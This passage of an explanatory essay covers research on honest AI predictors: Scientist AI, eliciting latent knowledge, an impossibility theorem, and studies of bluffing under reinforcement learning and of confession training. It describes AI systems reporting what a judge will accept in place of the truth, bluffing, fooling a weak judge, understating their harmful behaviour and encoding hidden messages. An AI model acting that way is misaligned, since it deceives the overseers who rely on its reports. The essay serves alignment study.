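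*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only inside the system's own model of the world. The system works out what would happen if nobody read its answer, so no real answers have to be erased. But the answer's accuracy then depends on how well the system models a world in which nobody reads it.

### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent proposal, the Scientist AI Predictor, which it describes as having no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. The predictor takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. The paper sets out requirements for the predictor's data, training and use, and argues that a predictor that meets them would be accurate and safe. The paper is theoretical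 and doesn't report a trained system.

A language model trained on ordinary text learns what people would write, including their mistakes, flattery and attempts to persuade. Bengio and colleagues would first rewrite every training record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act. For example, the record "the contractor's report of 3 May stated that the repair is sound" is true even if the contractor was wrong.

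The predictor has to explain why the contractor wrote that, and one possible explanation is that the repair is sound. Bengio and colleagues require a second component, the Explainer, to include the truth of any recorded claim among the possible explanations. The predictor must then assign that claim a probability, although the data don't include whether it is true.

In the earlier example, half of all repairs are sound and hold with probability 0.7, and the rest are shoddy and hold with probability 0.1. Suppose contractors call a sound repair sound 90% of the time, and a shoddy one sound 50% of the time. Without a contractor's report, the chance that a repair holds is 0.4. One favourable report raises it to 0.49, and a second, independent one raises it to 0.56. If the second contractor copied the first, the chance stays at 0.49. A model that imitates contractors would simply write that the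 repair is sound.

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from the initial assumptions and the data by the rules of probability:

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n).$$

Here $P_0$ is the prior, which favours simple explanations, and $D_n$ is the fixed dataset. The training loss must be zero for a predictor that matches $P_n$ on every question and positive for any other.

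Two of the premises behind this are empirical and could be false. One is that the simplest explanations of what people say will usually involve the facts they talk about, because one fact can account for many people's statements. The other is that a statement about an unobserved fact will keep its intended meaning for the predictor. Both seem plausible for pipes, which people also measure directly, but less certain in areas where nearly all the data are claims. Bengio and colleagues propose tests, such as checking whether the predictor gives the same probability to paraphrases and translations of a statement.

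### Training that ignores consequences

*The Case for Scientist AI*, an article by LawZero, which is developing the system, illustrates the remaining danger with a footballer at the World Cup. If he forecasts that Brazil will lose, he can make his forecast accurate by playing badly for Brazil. To avoid creating such incentives, Bengio and colleagues require that the loss, the update rule and the choice between saved versions of the predictor not depend on the actual, predicted or desired consequences of using its answers. This rules out passing gradients back from the agent's reward to the predictor and choosing predictors by the agent's results.

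The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including the effects of its own reports, as long as training never favours it for causing those effects. Reinforcement learning on old records also seems compatible with the rule. Wu and colleagues, for example, rewarded predictions for matching recorded states, which the predictions could not change.

One way to build such a loss is to split it in two:

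$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D_n) + J_{\text{future}}\bigl(Q_{\text{future}}; \operatorname{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\bigr).$$

$Q_{\text{past}}$ contains the predictor's beliefs about the data and what explains them, such as how fast iron pipes corrode. $Q_{\text{future}}$ contains its forecasts. The forecasts depend on those beliefs, but the stop-gradient, $\operatorname{sg}$, prevents the loss on the forecasts from changing the beliefs.

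Weighting the data can also introduce preferences. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues note that a classifier has a preference if its developer artificially gives one class double weight. Suppose a developer who wants to learn more from successes counts each successful repair twice. Under the logarithmic score, a predictor that would otherwise report 0.4 now reports $0.8/1.4 \approx 0.57$. The agent trained on these reports will then receive inflated rewards, even though nobody intended to reward optimism.

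Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, using symmetry. In a simple example, a point moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and any number it announces from 1/4 to 3/4 becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is correct, so the predictor can't choose between them on accuracy alone. It could drive the point towards position 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the point is to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right.

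In this example, the prior is symmetric between left and right, so for a consequence-invariant predictor, any pull towards 5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. Bengio and colleagues require training to treat mirror-image predictors alike, so that it can't favour one that steers to 5 over one that steers to −5. They don't require every predictor that appears during training to be symmetric, since an untrained network will be lopsided by chance.

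The protection has gaps. A predictor that always pushes the point back towards zero still satisfies the definition, because zero is its own mirror image. The symmetry argument also covers much less in the water network, because "holds" and "bursts" are not interchangeable once the predictor knows anything about pipes. Bengio and colleagues say the requirement is hard to verify from a predictor's behaviour, and that they haven't yet shown the split loss satisfies it.

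A forecast that people will read may change the outcome, so it needs one more step. The developer asks the Scientist AI for the probability that the repair will hold if the report is 0.5, if it is 0.6 and so on. Separate code, which people can inspect, then looks for a fixed point, meaning a report that equals the probability given that report. The Scientist AI therefore has to answer for every possible report, whereas a counterfactual oracle answers only for the case where nobody reads the report. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that how to make these answers accurate is an open problem.

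### The safety bound

Training might still accidentally produce a predictor with harmful aims. Bengio and colleagues address this with a theorem about a predictor with a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a harm the developer has specified. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the probability of the harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering.

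The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands with roughly equal training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are random, before training. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \cdot R.$$

The proof starts within each band, where the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most $C$ times the original share, and therefore at most $CR$. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most $CR$.

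If $R$ were one in a billion, training could make dangerous predictors a thousand times more common and the risk would still be at most one in a million. But if $C$ were also a billion, the bound would be 1, which doesn't limit the risk at all. So the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking that both numbers are small.

For $R$, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. To allow this, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

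Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem. Independence is the weakest part of the example because a network uses the same weights for every message. A single misconception, such as treating emotional dependence as harmless, could therefore produce all 10,000 mistakes together. If the mistakes were perfectly correlated, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors line up with directions in which predictors can vary widely without changing their loss. They would reply that such a misconception conflicts with other evidence and so raises the loss, but whether it does depends on how much the data contain about the harm.

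Consequence-invariance is a good reason to expect $C$ to be smaller than in ordinary reinforcement learning, though it doesn't give a value for $C$. Training never receives a signal about which predictors cause harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous ones only if danger happened to correlate with something it does respond to, such as accuracy.

Measuring $R$ is difficult too. Randomly initialised networks almost never predict well, so sampling them provides little information about the low-loss bands where training ends up. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within a band, and they note that this can refute a claim that $R$ is small but can't confirm it. For readers who doubt the assumption about $C$, they offer a weaker result. If the predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, then the predictor becomes safe in the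 limit, but this doesn't guarantee safety at any particular point during training.

### What the argument leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power. It measures expected harm under the posterior, which may differ from the harm that actually occurs. Bengio and colleagues also exclude misuse, hostile queries, deliberately skewed data, interactions between several such predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They acknowledge that a network might contain knowledge that it can't express as statements.

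Several of these exclusions matter when a predictor's reports train an agent. Under the theorem, a report of 0.6 in place of 0.4 is dangerous only if it contributes to the specified harm, so the bound allows the predictor to overrate ordinary repairs. Only the accuracy argument addresses that error, and it assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior with enough computation. The agent will also search for plans that the predictor overrates by honest mistake. The theorem excludes scattered mistakes because nothing coordinates them, but the agent's search can combine them into coordinated damage.

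Critics may also doubt that a disinterested predictor can compete with systems that plan, experiment and use tools. Bengio and colleagues reply that separate code can do those things and use the predictor to judge the results. The predictor may use a tool to answer the current question more accurately, but training must not reward it for how its tool use affects the world. This arrangement keeps the goals in readable code, but it also moves part of the safety problem into that code, and the paper offers no guarantee that the code is safe.

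The ban on choosing by consequences applies only within one training run. A company that builds several predictors over the years will probably keep developing the kind its customers like. If customers like high forecasts, the company is again selecting predictors by the consequences of their forecasts, even if its training code hasn't changed.

### New behaviour needs new data

The fixed dataset causes the most trouble when an agent learns from the reports, because the dataset contains no results for the agent's newer plans. Bengio and colleagues let the developer record what happens after the predictor's release and include it in a larger dataset for a later training run. The current run then does not reward the predictor for influencing those records.

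This deals with the incentive, but the old reports still affect the new data. The earlier plan that held 80% of the time with the best crew would enter the new dataset as a success. Each record therefore has to include the report, who saw it and which crew did the work, so that the next predictor can separate the effect of the crew from the quality of the plan. Even complete records won't help if the best crew did all of those repairs, because they won't show how the plan does with an ordinary crew.

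A developer could get cleaner data by borrowing an idea from the counterfactual oracle. The town would carry out a random sample of the agent's latest proposals, assign crews by lot and keep the predictor's reports hidden until the results were known. The next predictor would then learn about the agent's new behaviour from outcomes that the old predictor's reports couldn't affect, although those reports would still have shaped what the agent proposed. The town couldn't use the forecasts for the sampled repairs, and some of those repairs would fail.

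Timing is also a problem, because if the results take a year and the agent keeps training in the meantime, its proposals will have changed again before the new predictor is ready. The developer can pause the agent until the results arrive, but that loses much of the speed that made predicted rewards attractive. Otherwise, the agent has to keep learning from a predictor trained only on its older proposals.

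## When nobody can check the outcome

A developer can see whether a repair held by waiting a year. For some other outcomes, nobody ever learns what happened, so the developer has to score the predictor against somebody's opinion.

Suppose the town's repairs are behind walls, where inspectors can't see a slow leak. After a year, they pass every repair that held and five out of six that failed. If 40 repairs in 100 hold, the inspectors pass those 40 and 50 of the other 60, so 90% pass. A predictor scored by the quadratic rule against the verdict expects

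$$-0.9 \times 0.1 - (q - 0.9)^2,$$

which is −0.09 for a report of 0.9 and −0.34 for a report of 0.4. The rule is still strictly proper, but it now rewards the predictor for reporting the probability that the inspectors will pass the repair.

The agent then learns to hide pipes behind walls. Suppose another plan leaves the pipe exposed, where the inspectors would catch any failure, and the pipe holds with probability 0.6. The predictor gives 0.6 for the exposed pipe and 0.9 for the hidden one, so the agent proposes the hidden pipe even though it is the worse plan.

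The developer could correct the reports if the inspectors made the same mistakes about every plan. Let $\alpha$ be the share of failed repairs they pass and $\beta$ the share of good repairs they reject. A repair that holds with probability $p$ then passes with probability

$$v = \alpha + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 5/6$ and $\beta = 0$, the developer can recover $p$ as $6v - 5$, which turns 0.9 into 0.4. The correction also multiplies any error in the report by six. Without the correction, the agent would still rank the hidden plans correctly, because $v$ rises with $p$. The harm comes when error rates differ between plans, because training then moves the agent towards the plans that inspectors misjudge most.

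### Two reporters with the same score

The predictor may have information about the leak that the inspectors lack. Alignment researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such information eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the security camera will show for each proposed sequence of actions. People judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they like best.

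Some sequences of actions let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. To do so, it must in some sense have predicted the tampering, but the footage doesn't show it.

The obvious solution is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developer trains the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. A direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

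In every training case, the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They disagree only when the footage would fool a person. For the repair behind the wall, the direct translator reports 0.4 and the human simulator reports 0.9. If people mislabel even a few training cases in a predictable way, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

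Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their argument therefore doesn't show that ordinary training will produce a human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious whether it would. Christiano put the chance that some method works in every case at about 50%.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states the problem mathematically, using diagrams that show which variables affect which, what the agent observes and what determines its reward. The agent is the model that answers questions, the predictor in the water example. A variable is latent for the developer if the developer can't observe it, and the training reward can't depend directly on such a variable.

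The paper counts giving the most probable answer as honest, so a predictor that gives the repair a 0.4 chance of succeeding is honest if it says the repair will fail, and so is one that gives it a 0.1 chance. Rewarding true answers makes this kind of honesty optimal as long as the judge, who decides which answers were right, never makes a mistake. The paper's example is a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. If he is rewarded for every call that an infallible video review confirms, he does best to say what he thinks is most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong.

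The first theorem covers judges who make mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the predictor knows, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The repair behind the wall is an example, because it will probably fail but probably pass inspection. If training includes learnable mistakes, every predictor that always gives the best-rewarded answer is dishonest. Such a predictor is an "evaluation simulator", the paper's more general name for the human simulator.

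Random mistakes do less harm. Suppose the inspectors misjudge 20% of repairs, and nothing about a repair shows whether it will be one of them. The repair then passes with probability

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44.$$

Failure is still the more likely verdict, so the honest answer still earns the most. But unpredictable mistakes are harmless only if they don't change which verdict is more likely. If inspectors passed five out of six failed repairs, even by chance, "it will hold" would earn the most. The milder errors also affect a predictor that reports a probability, since it would report 0.44 instead of 0.4.

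The second theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method could produce any predictor that answers optimally in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the answer that the judge will accept. Both goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training and differ where the judge is wrong, so rewards for behaviour can't distinguish them. The argument also works for probabilities, because if the inspectors were right about every training repair, the chance of a repair holding always equalled its chance of passing inspection.

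So the theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but honest predictors could still be possible, and even likely. Its main assumption is that training doesn't favour any predictor over another that does equally well. Real training algorithms do, because they find some networks more easily than others, and nobody knows whether this favours honesty. The theorem concerns training that depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't apply if the developer also looks at how the predictor computes its answers.

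The paper also makes the simplifying assumptions that the developer and the predictor divide the world into the same variables and that every question has an unambiguous meaning. The first theorem also requires that the answer not affect the outcome, so it doesn't cover forecasts that change what they predict.

Proper scoring rules don't avoid the problem, because they apply to a forecaster that wants the reward and receives it for each forecast. Training also shapes what a model aims for, and the developer wants honest answers to questions that nobody will score. Even a model trained with a strictly proper rule on perfectly observed outcomes could have learned to predict the scorer's verdicts instead of the outcomes.

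### When bluffing pays

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards for tasks where only one of two possible answers can be checked. In one task, a language model sees a short program and says either that it is correct or that it has a bug. If the model claims a bug, it must give an input on which the program fails. A computer checks the input, and the model earns $r$ if the input exposes a bug and nothing if it doesn't. No test can prove that a program is correct, so the model earns $b$ every time it says "correct", even when the program is faulty and the answer is a bluff.

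If the model's attempts to expose bugs succeed with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model with GRPO, which reinforces answers that beat their group's average. In a group of $n$ answers to a faulty program, of which $k$ are bluffs, a bluff beats the average by

$$\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr).$$

Training therefore favours the bluff when $pr/b$ is below 1 and the honest attempt when it is above 1. (Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division by the group's standard deviation, which would have moved this threshold.)

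The same arithmetic applies to the water network if the predictor can either say that a repair has no leak or name the joint that leaks. A crew can check a named joint by opening the wall in one place, but would have to take down the whole wall to confirm that nothing leaks. If the predictor names the right joint 70% of the time, the developer has to set the reward for a confirmed leak at more than $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ times the reward for an unchecked all-clear.

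Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven conditions, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Two conditions used programs, and four used a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. On the logic task, they deliberately rewarded the model for claiming that a statement follows, even without a valid proof. In the seventh condition, the model answered school mathematics problems, with "I don't know" as the safe answer.

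No run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as at most 20% honest verdicts. Below 1, the result depended on whether the model improved in time. To show this, they compared the checker with a lottery that paid for honest verdicts at random, with the same average payment at the start of training. The table shows how often the model honestly said that a statement didn't follow:

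| Logic task | Starting $pr/b$ | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter proofs | 0.95 | 68–85% | All runs collapsed |
| Longer proofs | 0.92 | 20–47% | 0–0.2% |

The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at making them. On the shorter proofs, its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought $pr/b$ above 1 while there were still enough honest attempts to reinforce. The lottery provided no incentive to improve. On the longer proofs, the model improved too late to recover fully within 160 training steps. But when Bottman and Oblomkov first trained it by rewarding only valid proofs and refutations, then switched to the same reward as in the runs above, it ended 78–82% honest.

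A developer can also reward honest attempts too heavily. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs that the two code models called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. Learning to call faulty programs "buggy" also made the models say it about correct ones, even though false alarms earned no reward. At a ratio of 2, the shares hardly changed. A leak predictor trained at too high a ratio might report leaks in sound pipes, and the agent would then lose reward for good repairs.

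Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether the bluffing models still represented the difference between statements that follow and statements that don't. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell the two apart. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one statement of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time, so the models still represented the difference. However, at its original cutoff, the probe misclassified 55–98% of the statements that didn't follow, which would have misled a developer who relied on its classifications.

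These results come from small models and fairly artificial tasks, and many conditions near the threshold had only one run. The threshold for programs could lie anywhere between 0.95 and 2. But the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model stop reporting a distinction it still represents, and that a developer can partly predict this from the rewards and the model's initial success rate.

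### Paying for confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from everything else. After answering, the model is instructed to write a confession that lists what the answer was supposed to achieve, whether it achieved each one, and anything the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

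OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model broke instructions and how often it then failed to confess. It would mean the model failed to confess to about 9% of its violations if it had broken instructions in half of the cases, or 44% if it had broken them in a tenth.

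The most relevant experiment used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. During training, the model learned to fool the weak judge, whose ratings of the answers rose while a stronger judge rated them less and less accurate. But the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its violations. According to OpenAI, this is because telling the truth and pointing to the evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will pass the judge.

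That explanation is more convincing for some facts than for others. In OpenAI's published example, the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences with false word counts and then confessed that the counts were wrong, which a judge could check by counting. The predictor in the water example would have to confess that a repair probably leaks behind a wall, where the judge can't look. Denying the leak doesn't take an elaborate story, so lying would be as easy as telling the truth. Confessions are therefore likely to work better for what a model did in its answer than for what it has inferred about the world.

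OpenAI reports that most missed violations came from genuine confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous. It describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

Without such training, models show little knowledge of their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read descriptions of situations and said how they would act. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did, and they understated their harmful behaviour. Predicting how they would act is harder than describing an answer they have just given.

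A confession can also be false. In a test in *"Did you lie?"* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to each of four traits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 7 or 8 of 40 questions. Two Qwen models admitted to each trait at most once.

The confession and the answer come from the same network, so training one may change the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the confession into a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model writes its main answer. It also describes an earlier method that trained models to admit simple factual mistakes. Those models then admitted to hidden objectives more often, which is some evidence that training honesty on easy questions can improve it on hard ones.

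If a confession lowers the agent's reward, a predictor with a stake in that reward also has a reason to stay silent.

### Checking whether answers agree

When nobody can check an answer directly, a developer can still check whether it is consistent with the predictor's other answers. If the predictor gives a repair a 0.9 chance of holding and a 0.4 chance of failing, at least one number is wrong. The same is true if it gives the repair a higher chance of lasting two years than of lasting one.

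These consistency checks don't detect a predictor that reports the probability that a repair will pass inspection instead of the probability that it works. Passing is a real event, so its probabilities obey the same rules. The chances of passing and failing add up to 1, and a repair can't be more likely to pass two inspections than to pass the first.

A better check compares the report with consequences that the developer can measure. A leak behind a wall raises the flow through the water meter at night. The developer can score forecasts of the meter reading against the actual reading, so the predictor has to account for the leak in those forecasts. If it forecasts an extra 200 litres a night but also reports that the repair will hold, the developer should ask why. Christiano and colleagues' main example of a model that knows its answer is wrong is one that correctly forecasts an event's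 effects while reporting that the event didn't happen. But the predictor could attribute the extra water to a customer who has started filling a swimming pool at night.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter can always find a story that passes such checks, and that finding one sometimes takes less computation than translating the predictor's knowledge. They say this argument is far from conclusive, so there may be a check that makes lying take more computation than answering honestly.

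The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest proposal that compares answers about almost identical situations. In its example, a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera, a little faster in each version. Once the screen goes up between two frames, a person watching would no longer notice, so the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator keeps answering "stolen". The developer could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the situation has hardly changed. For the water network, engineers could compare forecasts for the same leak at points further and further behind the wall. If the reported chance of holding jumps from 0.4 to 0.9 where the leak goes out of sight, the predictor is probably forecasting the inspection.

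A small change is hard to define. The proposal measured how much the predictor's internal state changed, but the Alignment Research Center replied that this state might work like a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change with a large effect. In that case, even an honest reporter's answers would change sharply after a small change in the state. Engineers can avoid this problem by making a small physical change, such as moving a leak by a few centimetres, but only for faults they already know about.

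### Comparing independent predictors

A second predictor can reveal mistakes that only the first one makes. Suppose each predictor's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between their reports then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a gap of 0.5 almost certainly means that something is wrong with one of them, though it doesn't show which.

Two predictors trained on the same inspectors' verdicts will both give 0.9, but their agreement isn't evidence about the leak. Starting them from different random weights helps only with errors caused by chance in training. The developer needs predictors trained on different information, such as inspection records for one and meter readings for the other. If the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.4, the town has a good reason to open that wall.

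Rewarding the predictors for agreeing would be a mistake. If each receives $-(q_1 - q_2)^2$, they score the same whether both report 0.4 or both report 0.9. Zero-sum scoring doesn't help either when the score depends on the inspectors' verdict, because the predictor that better forecasts that verdict wins, even if the verdict is wrong.

Some entrants in the contest suggested rewarding the reporter if its answers helped a second model reconstruct the predictor's internal state, since honest answers should contain useful information. The Alignment Research Center found that the reporter could instead pass on the information in code, by varying its phrasing or by choosing its answers to questions people have no opinion about, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Tighter rules on wording and consistency would make this harder but might not stop it.

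### Opening some of the walls

The most reliable substitute is to test a few randomly chosen repairs, as with the agent's proposals. If the town opens a random 5% of the walls and scores only those forecasts, the best report is again 0.4, as long as the predictor can't tell in advance which walls the town will open.

The developer should resist scoring the other 95% against the inspectors' verdicts. If a share $s$ of the forecasts gets a score against the truth and the rest against the verdict, the best report under the quadratic rule is

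$$q = s\,p + (1-s)\,v.$$

With $s = 0.05$, this is $0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.875$. The verdicts on unopened repairs almost completely cancel the effect of the verdicts on opened ones. Leaving the unopened repairs unscored gives the predictor less to learn from but keeps its incentive right.

A small sample can detect a large bias. Suppose the town opens 20 walls whose repairs the predictor gave a 0.9 chance of holding. About 18 should have held, but if the true rate is 0.4, only about 8 will have. Rare failures are much harder to find. If one repair in 1,000 has a hidden fault that the predictor doesn't report, a sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including one. The town would have to open about 3,000 walls to raise that chance to 95%.

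Some rare faults are easier for engineers to create than to find. Christiano and colleagues consider a version of this in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then reports what really happened. Similarly, an engineer could plant leaks that the inspectors will miss, then label those cases correctly. A predictor that imitates the inspectors would get those cases wrong, so training would move it away from imitating them.

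The predictor might then imitate a better inspector who looks for every trick an engineer could think of. It would get all the planted cases right but still fail to report a fault that no engineer understands. Christiano and colleagues also considered using AI assistants to improve people's understanding. They objected that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding an explanation people can follow, so the predictor could still rely on patterns its judges don't understand.

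Waiting for the outcome catches faults that eventually become visible, including some that nobody thought to look for. A leak too small for the inspectors to notice may bring down the wall after three years, and the developer can then score the old forecast if the records still link the collapse to the repair. Other harms never become visible this way. If a new sealant slowly releases a chemical that nobody tests for, the town finds a dry pipe when it opens the wall, and the predictor gets the top score for saying that the repair is fine.
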